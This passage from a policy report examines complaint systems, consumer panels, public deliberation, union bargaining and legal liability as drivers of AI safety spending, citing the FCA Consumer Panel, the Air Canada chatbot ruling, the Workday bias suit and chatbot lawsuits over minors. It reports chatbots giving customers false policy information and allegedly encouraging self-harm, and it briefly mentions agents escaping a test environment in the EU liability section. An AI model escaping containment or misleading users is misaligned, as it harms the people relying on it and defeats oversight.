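A count of complaints can hide this problem. In a separate FTC working paper, Raval found that areas with more Black residents file more complaints per person. Both findings can be true if people in these areas suffer more fraud but report a smaller share of it. A company that only counted complaints might conclude that it was hearing plenty from these customers.

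The size of a loss also affects how often victims complain. One fraud had more than 12 million victims, who lost about $40 to $90 each, and it drew 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. Another had 1,801 victims, who lost about $2,800 each, and it drew 144 complaints per 1,000. The larger fraud cost its victims nearly 100 times as much in total, even at the low end of the estimate, but produced only about 16 times as many complaints. Small harms that AI does to many people could be similarly underreported.

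Making it easier to complain increases the number of complaints but does not necessarily bring in the missing groups. In October 2020 the FTC cut its online form from seven steps to two and told visitors that reports would help protect their community. Grosz and Raval compared complaints just before and after the change and found that completed online complaints rose by 28% over the following month. The complaints were also easier to read and 36% shorter, which suggests that less confident writers had started filing them. But the increase was, if anything, smaller among Black and Latino consumers than among white and Asian consumers.

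### Rights to complain and agencies' capacity

People in the EU can complain about a company's AI even if they are not its customers. The GDPR lets them complain to a data protection authority about the use of their personal data. It also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The AI Act adds a right to complain to the authorities that supervise AI systems. It also lets people ask a deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But the EU has delayed most duties for such systems, so some deployers may not yet keep the records needed for a good explanation.

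The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, people can dispute errors in their credit files, and patients can appeal insurance denials. Some states have begun to require a human role in these denials, KFF reports, but the Trump administration holds that state AI laws should not apply.

Even a good explanation may not prove that a decision was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over algorithms by how much evidence the challengers could obtain. Several credit and consumer cases in which they had full access to the evidence ended in a remedy, including the CFPB's case against Citibank. A dispute over the insurer Lemonade's use of AI in claims, in which they had no access, was still unresolved. However, regulators brought most of the successful cases, and their legal powers may have mattered as much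 as the evidence.

The CFPB can still pass complaints on quickly. In 2025 it sent 97% of the complaints it forwarded within a day, and companies answered more than 99% on time. Companies closed 53% with only an explanation, 37% with help other than money, such as a corrected record, and fewer than 1% with a payment. Complaints about credit cards led to a payment more often, in 12% of cases. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled which complaints lead to a payment and found that results also depend on the company.

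The CFPB is less willing to act on the patterns it sees. American Banker's *Trump's CFPB rescinds 70 guidance and enforcement documents* reports that it withdrew nearly 70 documents as part of a radical cut in enforcement. The agency has also made complaining harder. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that it blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for the surge in complaints. People with an error in their credit file must now dispute it with the credit bureau before they turn to the CFPB. The extra step may stop some false complaints, but people with real ones may also give up.

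### Making complaints a better guide

Critics usually object that complaints come from the most vocal customers and often concern minor irritations. The CFPB made a similar argument when it called the narratives a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". The CFPB is right that complaint counts cannot show how common a harm is. Grosz and Raval's results also partly support the objection, because the simpler form mainly attracted reports of unwanted sales calls and impostors, which cost most recipients nothing.

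Complaints still contain useful information. Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints later faced more enforcement actions and larger settlements, and had lower satisfaction scores from Consumer Reports, an independent testing organisation. A single detailed complaint can also lead an engineer to a fault, even if the person who wrote it is atypical. Raval's comparison of the two frauds suggests that people often don't report small losses, so complaints about minor harms do not always crowd out those about serious ones.

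An agency or firm can correct for some of the bias by giving more weight to complaints from groups that rarely complain. Raval calculates that complaints from mostly Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. With these weights, the estimated rate of fraud in heavily Black areas is more than three times that in areas with few Black residents, although the raw complaint rates differ only slightly. But the weights come from nine fraud cases and may not suit complaints about AI, and they can't reveal harms that nobody reports.

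Outreach could bring in some of the missing complaints. In March 2021 the FTC began working with legal aid organisations to collect reports from poorer communities. They may be able to reach people who would not trust a federal agency or think of contacting one. Grosz and Raval's study covers only the new form and does not measure what this programme achieved.

Agencies could also label complaints that involve AI. Asking the people who complain would work for chatbots but not for software they can't see. The company would be a better source, since it already has to answer each complaint the CFPB forwards and could state whether an automated system contributed to the decision. Companies might understate their use of AI, so the agency would need to check some of the answers.

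To learn how often a system is wrong, a firm or regulator has to examine cases that nobody complained about. Suppose independent physicians reviewed a random 1,000 of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that patients did not appeal, and found 200 to be wrong. The estimated error rate for all the unappealed denials would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, or roughly 640,000 to 820,000 wrongful denials. Reviewers could also compare error rates for decisions made with and without AI. Such a review would catch errors even when patients do not know their rights, are too ill to appeal or do not suspect that software was involved.

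## Consumer panels and public deliberation

A consumer panel is a standing group that advises a regulator or a company on behalf of consumers. It can look into a harm that victims have not noticed and so never complained about. But a firm loses nothing by ignoring the panel unless someone with power over the firm, such as a regulator, acts on that advice.

### How a statutory panel works

In the UK, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, to maintain a panel that represents consumers. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Terms of Reference* let the FCA's board appoint members, usually for no more than two three-year terms. The Treasury must approve the choice of chair.

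The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 11 members at the end of March 2026, with backgrounds in fields such as consumer law, debt collection and data. The chair, Chris Pond, is a former MP and minister who has run two charities. The members are therefore specialists in consumers' problems, not a cross-section of consumers. In an advert for new members, the FCA (2025) asked for at least 35 days' work a year for £15,000 and ruled out people currently employed by the firms it regulates or by consumer lobbying groups. If all 11 members worked the minimum, they would work 385 days a year in total, less than two full-time employees.

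The Panel can ask the FCA for any information it reasonably needs, and the FCA must supply it promptly. The Panel has no such power over banks or insurers. Members must keep the FCA's information confidential. They must also warn the FCA before they raise a new issue in public, and the FCA must give the Panel similar warning.

The FCA's duty to answer the Panel is loose. Under the original text of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator had to give the Panel written reasons whenever it disagreed. Under the current text, in *Part 1A The Regulators*, the FCA must consider what the Panel tells it and publish responses "from time to time". The old written reasons did not have to be published, but the FCA can now leave issues out of its responses. In its reply to the 2023/24 reports of its six advisory panels, the FCA (2025) acknowledged that it had not responded to every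 issue.

### What the Panel said about AI and what followed

In 2022 Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with money and legal problems, found that people of colour were paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The Panel then commissioned its main research on AI, a review of published research and interviews with eight experts, to find out whether algorithms were causing similar harm elsewhere in finance. The results came out in September 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSCP final report on financial services firms' personal data use* (2023).

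The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data* describes widespread concern and anecdotal evidence of bias, but little proof that algorithms were the direct cause. Outsiders could not see how firms used personal data, and only the FCA could make firms reveal it. The Panel asked the FCA to investigate and publish examples of good and poor practice. It also wanted firms to disclose which data they used in decisions about customers and to name a person accountable for their algorithms.

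As part of its investigation, the FCA published *A literature review on bias in supervised machine learning* and then analysed mortgage prices. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes AI research note on price differences by demographic characteristics* (2025) reports that prices did not differ by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or health after the FCA allowed for risk and type of mortgage. But different groups had different types of mortgage, and the FCA could not tell whether borrowers had chosen them or had been offered nothing else. If a lender's software steered some groups towards more expensive types, this comparison would not detect it. The samples were also too small to compare ethnic minorities with one another, according to Financial Institutions News. The analysis did not cover car insurance, where the concern had started.

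The FCA published the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026, three years after the Panel first asked for them and after it had repeated the request. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) links the guidance to a parliamentary committee's recommendation that the FCA publish some by the end of 2026, and notes that firms had struggled to see how existing rules applied to AI. The Panel may have helped build the case, but the timing suggests that the committee's deadline mattered more.

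Requests for new duties on firms have had less success. The FCA has long said it will not write AI-specific rules. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* consulted consumer groups as well as firms. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will not change the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, or the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Clearer guidance may still make those rules more effective, but it does not give customers the list of data that the Panel wanted them to have.

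The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Annual Report 2024/2025* counts 95 discussions with the FCA, 44 consultation responses and 11 reports to its board. These figures measure the Panel's activity but don't show whether any firm changed its spending. Measuring the Panel's effect on safety spending would require comparing firms' controls before and after the FCA acted on the Panel's advice.

### Super-complaints

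A super-complaint gives consumer groups a firmer right to an answer. Under *Part 16A Consumer protection and competition* of the same Act, certain bodies can complain to the FCA that a feature of a financial market "is, or appears to be, significantly damaging the interests of consumers". The FCA must publish a response within 90 days saying what it will do and why, even if it decides to do nothing.

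Financial Planning Today's *Government confirms financial services super-complainants* lists four bodies with this right, and the Panel is not one of them. The four are Citizens Advice, the consumer organisation Which?, the Consumer Council for Northern Ireland and the Federation of Small Businesses.

Which? used the procedure to argue that the home and travel insurance markets were failing customers, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Which? super-complaint to the FCA* explains. The FCA publicly agreed to analyse one of the issues and said existing work would cover another, according to HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint* (2026). It rejected the charge that it was failing to enforce the law, but promised an update by the end of 2026, which gave Which? a date on which to check progress.

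The procedure could suit AI harms that individuals cannot detect, because the consumer body does not need to find a customer who can prove that software treated her unfairly. The consumer body still has to present a reasoned case, and firms usually hold the best evidence. The procedure also covers only financial services and claims management, so it would not help job applicants rejected by biased software.

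Consumer groups have so far raised AI with the FCA in ways that do not start the 90-day clock. Which? (2026) and Citizens Advice both sent submissions to the Mills Review. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* warns that chatbots' financial advice can lack nuance and cite fictional cases.

### Asking ordinary people about AI

Deliberative exercises are meant to show what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a subject, which opinion polls seldom allow. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and a health research centre in Manchester held two citizens' juries on AI. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts, discussing the evidence and voting.

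*Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on jurors who had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. The jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to change or whether to object.

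The regulator drew on these results when it changed official advice in 2020. Its guidance, published with the Alan Turing Institute, tells organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The guidance is not binding, so it does not require employers to spend anything.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a larger exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans voted online on rules for a chatbot's behaviour and could propose their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. The public's principles shared about half of their ideas with the company's own, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

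The experimental model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and it did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to those it used for its commercial Claude 3 models, a small change to the product's design. But participants voted separately without debating one another, and Anthropic decided how to combine their statements. It also left out statements that divided participants, such as those on whether AI should favour the common good over individual liberty, although such disputes are often the hardest for a company to settle alone.

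Neither exercise asked people to divide a safety budget. Jurors can prefer an explainable hiring system without saying how much an employer should pay for it or which other safeguard the employer should give up.

### Workers who can refuse

Workers' representatives have a power that consumer panels lack, because their members can strike. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, then won a contract that gave writers a say in whether they used AI. Studios could not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. Writers could still choose to use AI if the studio agreed.

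The 2023 contracts between the Las Vegas hotel and casino workers' union and the large casino companies included severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminated a worker's job. A bartender with ten years' service would get $20,000. If she would otherwise lose $60,000 before finding similar work, her employer would cover a third of that loss instead of none. Few executives in Just Capital's surveys wanted to spend much on displaced workers, but a contract like this makes their preference less important.

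Bargaining mainly protects people who already have jobs and a union. If a casino never hires someone because a machine serves the drinks, that person gets no severance and has no vote on the contract. Customers may not gain either, since a union can secure its members' pay without making the software safer for anyone else.

### Whether lay rankings should steer money

Giving the public more influence over safety budgets would be a mistake if the public ranked risks badly. For the 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems by the cancer, other illness, ecological damage and economic losses that each caused. They found that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own estimates of risk. Hazardous waste sites received a lot of money and attention, though the specialists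 did not rate them among the worst risks. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, ranked high for risk but received little effort.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds, partly because Congress had fixed much of the agency's work by law. The specialists also judged the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because earlier spending had worked. They did not consider whether people had chosen a risk or how fairly it was distributed.

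Those omissions matter to most people, as the psychologist Paul Slovic showed in *Perception of Risk*, also from 1987. In one study he described, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of 15 experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

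Lay people estimated that nuclear power killed few people in an average year but thought a bad year could be catastrophic. Experts' rankings followed expected deaths closely, while lay rankings also reflected dread, lack of control, unfamiliarity and whether the people in danger were the ones who benefited. Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and that policy should take it into account.

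Critics reply that counting dread and unfairness as part of risk can lead to more deaths. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm and the politicians who respond to it push agencies to spend heavily on tiny dangers. Tengs and Graham estimated in 1996 that 185 life-saving measures in the United States cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,000 more. Lobbying and badly written laws, as well as public opinion, could explain some of that waste. But anyone who would accept more deaths in order to reduce dread or unfairness should have to state how many they would accept.

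A firm should ask the public how much a harm matters, and use tests and records to find out how often it happens. In the earlier model of the insurer, suppose people think a wrongful denial by software is twice as bad as the financial estimate implies, because patients did not choose the system and cannot question it. If that is a considered judgement, the total harm doubles from $100 million to $200 million, and the ideal spending on denials rises from $3.00 million to $3.69 million. If people instead think the fault is twice as likely as it really is, their ranking leads to the same increase, but the extra money is wasted.

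Experts have less of an advantage over the public in judging how often AI causes harm than they had with X-rays, because there is no reliable annual death toll to consult. The specialists in the Delphi study also gave high odds to catastrophes, so the familiar picture of calm experts and a frightened public does not fit AI.

### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in the 1990s for ranking risks that considers both facts and values. They invented a school, Centerville Middle School, and wrote a short summary of each danger its pupils faced, such as bus accidents and food poisoning. Every summary used the same headings, including expected deaths and injuries, the uncertainty of the estimates and how much parents or pupils could control the risk.

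Participants first ranked the risks individually. They also stated how much weight each heading deserved, and the researchers calculated a second ranking from those weights. Groups then discussed the differences and agreed on a ranking, after which participants could revise their own. A participant whose two rankings conflicted could consider whether she had misread a summary or misjudged what she cared about.

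The main test, published in 2001, involved 218 professional risk managers. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, different groups produced similar orders, and most participants were satisfied with the result. Agreement was lower for a set of risks that differed more on the various headings. Because the participants were professionals, the results are weak evidence about the general public, but Willis and colleagues later adapted the method for lay people ranking environmental risks, with broadly similar results. Agreement between the two procedures also doesn't show that rankings are stable over time, since people could change their minds after a scandal.

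The method needs decent estimates for the summaries, and for many AI risks nobody has them. It would work better inside one company than for AI as a whole. An insurer could review a random sample of its denials, show the results to members and patients' relatives alongside figures for data breaches, and ask them to rank the two risks.

### Capture, token consultation and missing budgets

A panel may come to share the outlook of the organisation that appoints it. The FCA chooses the Consumer Panel's members, provides its staff and agrees its budget. The ban on current industry employees and the term limits protect the Panel from capture by firms more than from capture by the FCA. The Panel still criticises the FCA openly. In its 2024/25 report, it objected to the FCA's decision to stop requiring firms to have a board member who champions the Consumer Duty, and complained that industry had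 a stronger voice than consumers.

The FCA's influence is easier to see in the Panel's agenda. Of the 41 consultation responses the Panel listed for 2025/26, 11 were about cryptoassets or stablecoins and none had AI in its title. The Panel had far more crypto proposals to answer because the FCA was writing rules for crypto and not for AI. The Panel did raise AI in meetings, but a small panel that spends its time on the regulator's proposals has less time for risks the regulator has not yet taken up. The research it funded itself was on financial advice and then on small businesses.

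Consultation can also be a formality. In its published reply to the 2023/24 reports, the FCA mentions the Panel's work on bias as a contribution to the debate but does not answer its recommendations one by one. A 90-day deadline like the one for super-complaints would make it harder to leave recommendations unanswered. According to ITWeb, South Africa's financial regulator also has an 11-member consumer advisory panel, which publishes annual reports assessing how well the regulator responds to consumers' needs.

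Panels that companies set up for themselves are weaker still. In 2022 most members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of Taser-carrying drones. After a school shooting, the company announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the resignations and the publicity they brought led Axon to pause the project.

Even an honest, well-informed panel may recommend changes that a firm has a financial reason to refuse. If a panel persuaded the insurer in the earlier model to divide its safety budget in the way that is best overall, the insurer's own expected losses would rise by about $1.2 million a year, while other people's would fall by about $5.4 million. A panel that controlled part of the budget could make that change itself, but an advisory panel would need managers who care about other people's losses or a regulator that requires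 the change.

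## Liability and insurance

A court, unlike an advisory panel, can make a firm pay for harm to other people. **Liability**, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, raises the firm's cost share. Insurance turns the uncertain cost of damages into a yearly premium, which may or may not depend on how careful the firm is.

### How expected damages change a budget

In the earlier model, the health insurer bore 10% of the cost of wrongful denials and spent $0.69 million on preventing them. Suppose this 10% comes from appeals and lost members, and patients can now also sue. If they claim for 30% of the harm, win half of those claims and recover their full losses when they win, damages add 15 percentage points to the insurer's cost share. The insurer would then spend $1.61 million on prevention, and expected harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million.

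That is still well short of the ideal $3.00 million, because most of the harm never leads to an award. To make the insurer bear the whole cost in this example, courts would have to award six times the loss. Punitive damages can raise an award above the loss, but courts generally reserve them for outrageous conduct.

The result also depends on the legal rule. Under **strict liability**, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under **negligence**, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts treated spending $3.00 million as reasonable care and every victim sued and won, the insurer would spend that amount under either rule.

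When few victims recover anything, a negligence rule can fail to produce reasonable care. Spending the $3.00 million needed to meet the standard of care would cost the insurer $3.10 million in all, including its own share of the remaining harm. Spending less and compensating 15% of the harm would cost it $2.61 million, so it would rather be negligent. It would meet the standard only if patients could recover at least about 31% of the harm.

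In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) identified another difference between the two rules, in how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Suppose the software saves the insurer $3.5 million a year and benefits nobody else. Even with ideal safeguards, it costs society $4 million a year, $3 million for prevention and $1 million in remaining harm, so nobody should run it. Under a negligence rule, a careful insurer pays $3.10 million and keeps running it at a profit. Under strict liability with full compensation, the insurer would lose $0.5 million a year and stop. But full compensation gives victims less reason to be careful, which matters for products whose safety depends partly on the user.

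### Harms that courts miss

Many losses are too small to sue over. If a billing chatbot overcharges a million customers by $20 each, the total harm is $20 million, but no customer would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine the claims, unless the customers have agreed to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), xAI failed to force arbitration in a class action over automatic subscription renewals because its sign-up page did not make the terms conspicuous enough.

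Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was small too, but a tribunal for minor disputes made it worth bringing. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement discount later. The policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including about C$651 in damages.

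The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The decision alone would hardly affect a safety budget. If 1,000 passengers had each lost C$651 in the same way and only Moffatt had claimed, the airline would have paid damages for 0.1% of the harm.

Other victims cannot prove that AI caused their loss. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its recruitment system had rejected him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so a vendor might be liable for discrimination even though it does not hire the applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim,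 and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and reject other group claims. It argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. It also notes that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. According to Bot Mutiny, the hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

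The comparison of outcomes is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. In the earlier example of biased screening, applicants' individual reports would not reveal the difference between rejection rates of 82% and 80%, and no single applicant could show that she would probably have got an interview without the bias. Group claims can use statistics, so whether applicants may sue together could largely determine how much of this harm a vendor pays for.

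A firm may also owe more than it can pay. If the health insurer had only $20 million in assets, it could pay at most a fifth of the damages for a failure that caused $100 million in harm. The company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes the company's reference to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and describes trouble with revenue. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but people with unresolved claims must usually compete with other creditors for what is left.

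Contracts determine which company ultimately pays. If a vendor caps its liability to a client at one year's fees of $200,000, and a fault leads to $5 million in claims against the client, the client bears 96% of the loss, although only the vendor can retrain the model. This arrangement may still work if the client can prevent the harm by using the system differently. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a banking example in which JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes. Developers sometimes accept a loss instead. Microsoft and several others promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These contracts do not bind outsiders, who may still sue whichever company the law holds responsible.

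### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four conditions for choosing between damages after an accident and rules beforehand. Liability has the advantage if firms know more than regulators about the risk and how to reduce it. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check careful firms too. Regulation has the advantage if a firm could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

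| Condition | Privacy leak | Biased hiring | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm know more than a regulator? | Yes, about its own systems | Yes, if it keeps and checks the data | Partly; governments know more about some threats |
| Could the firm pay for the harm? | Usually | Usually | Probably not |
| Would it face a suit? | Often, if victims learn of the leak | Rarely | Yes, but a criminal's role makes the outcome uncertain |
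| Is liability cheap to administer? | Only if victims sue together | No, because proof needs experts and employers' data | Yes, compared with constant supervision |

Liability can give firms much of their incentive to prevent privacy leaks once a law requires them to tell the victims. Equifax, a US credit bureau, agreed in 2019 to provide up to $425 million for consumers after a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. That is less than $3 per person, but the total is large enough to matter to a company. Secret misuse is harder to punish. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that outside reviewers had read millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Users could not have discovered such reviews from the chatbot's answers.

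Biased hiring calls for both liability and regulation. Employers and vendors can compare selection rates more easily than any regulator can, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to sue. A duty to test the software and publish the results would give applicants evidence, provided someone enforces it. New York City has required bias audits since 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's own check of the same companies had found one.

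The case for regulating in advance is strongest for catastrophic misuse. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon, the harm could exceed the developer's entire worth, and once the developer was bankrupt, further deaths would not increase what it paid. A court would also have to decide whether the developer or the attacker caused the harm. OpenAI already faces a similar question in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, while OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

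Regulators may set the wrong standard. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation can make firms that expect to escape lawsuits meet a minimum standard, and liability can give other firms a reason to do more than the rules require.

### European law

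The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and it classes software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but the victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

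Some countries will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament five days before the deadline. He adds that a manufacturer can be liable for a missing security update while it still controls the software.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, and according to its preamble, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not trigger liability on its own. A claim over a biased hiring program or Moffatt's fare would therefore need to rest on another law. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, so a deployer that does this can take on the developer's liability.

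The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims prove fault under national law, including in discrimination cases, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some circumstances. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

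One Green member wants such an act to cover testing and development. That would matter for agents that escape a test environment, since product liability generally begins only when a company supplies a product or puts it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) also discusses with the Socialist member Brando Benifei how hard it is to assign responsibility among the several companies behind one AI system.

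### American law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most cases rest on older state law about negligence, defective products and deception. Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work. Her bill would leave more of the loss with the professionals, who can check a model's answers but have no way to fix it.

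States have started to stop defendants from blaming AI for harm. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Claimants must still prove causation, which is the harder problem for most applicants.

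California's frontier AI law addresses catastrophic risks with fines of up to $1 million per violation and gives victims no new right to compensation. The maximum fine is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that the law sets as the threshold for a catastrophe. It therefore gives developers a reason to publish the required documents, but only a small incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

### Chatbots and children

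The lawsuits over chatbots and minors are the closest thing to a test of whether liability changes AI products, because companies announced safety measures within days of several of these suits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with the service's chatbots.

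| Date | Lawsuits | Company changes | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces crisis messages and changes for minors the same day | |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers three days later | |
| January 2025 | | | California senator introduces a bill on companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | Parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI describes planned safeguards the same day | |
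| September 2025 | | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Senate holds a hearing on chatbots |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | California enacts its bill; senators propose a federal ban on AI companions for minors |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | |

California's law cannot have required the company's 2024 changes, because no legislator had introduced it yet. Setzer's death alone does not seem to have prompted them either, since the company announced them eight months later, on the day his mother sued.

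But a lawsuit also brings publicity, so the timing doesn't show whether companies feared damages, losing users or provoking legislators. Companies had probably prepared the same-day announcements in advance, either because they expected the suit or because the work was already under way. Press coverage can sometimes produce changes without a new lawsuit from a family. In August 2025, Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers two weeks after Reuters published internal guidelines that had permitted "sensual" chats with children. Character.AI's decision on open-ended chats came the day after the senators proposed their ban. Internal documents, which lawsuits can reveal, would be better evidence of companies' motives than any timeline.

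A settlement that specifies safety changes provides a firmer link between liability and safety spending. In August 2026 Meta agreed to sweeping measures to protect children on Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). That agreement settled claims by state attorneys general about social media, but the new state suits against OpenAI make similar arguments. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. A state can often prove deception without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits avoid part of the difficulty that families face.

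In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated the app as a product where her complaint concerned its design. The case settled before a jury could decide it. Whether a chatbot is a product is now at issue before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, who is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The company argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect it from strict product liability. The families answer that ChatGPT's designers chose emotional intimacy over safety and that such choices are product defects (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). If OpenAI wins on this, the families can still claim negligence but will have to show that the company was careless.

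### Whether liability made other industries safer

Research on pollution provides some of the best evidence on safety spending itself. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries that the ruling affected with others and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution controls, not higher production. A large technology company that puts a risky AI product in a thinly funded subsidiary would have a similar incentive to spend less on safety.

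Liability for other people's misconduct can also work. Many US states let victims sue a bar that served a drunk customer who then caused a crash. A 2011 review of research found that such laws were associated with a median fall of 6.4% in alcohol-related road deaths, with estimates from 3.7% to 11.3%. But a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, while an AI developer may see only a few ambiguous messages from someone planning an attack.

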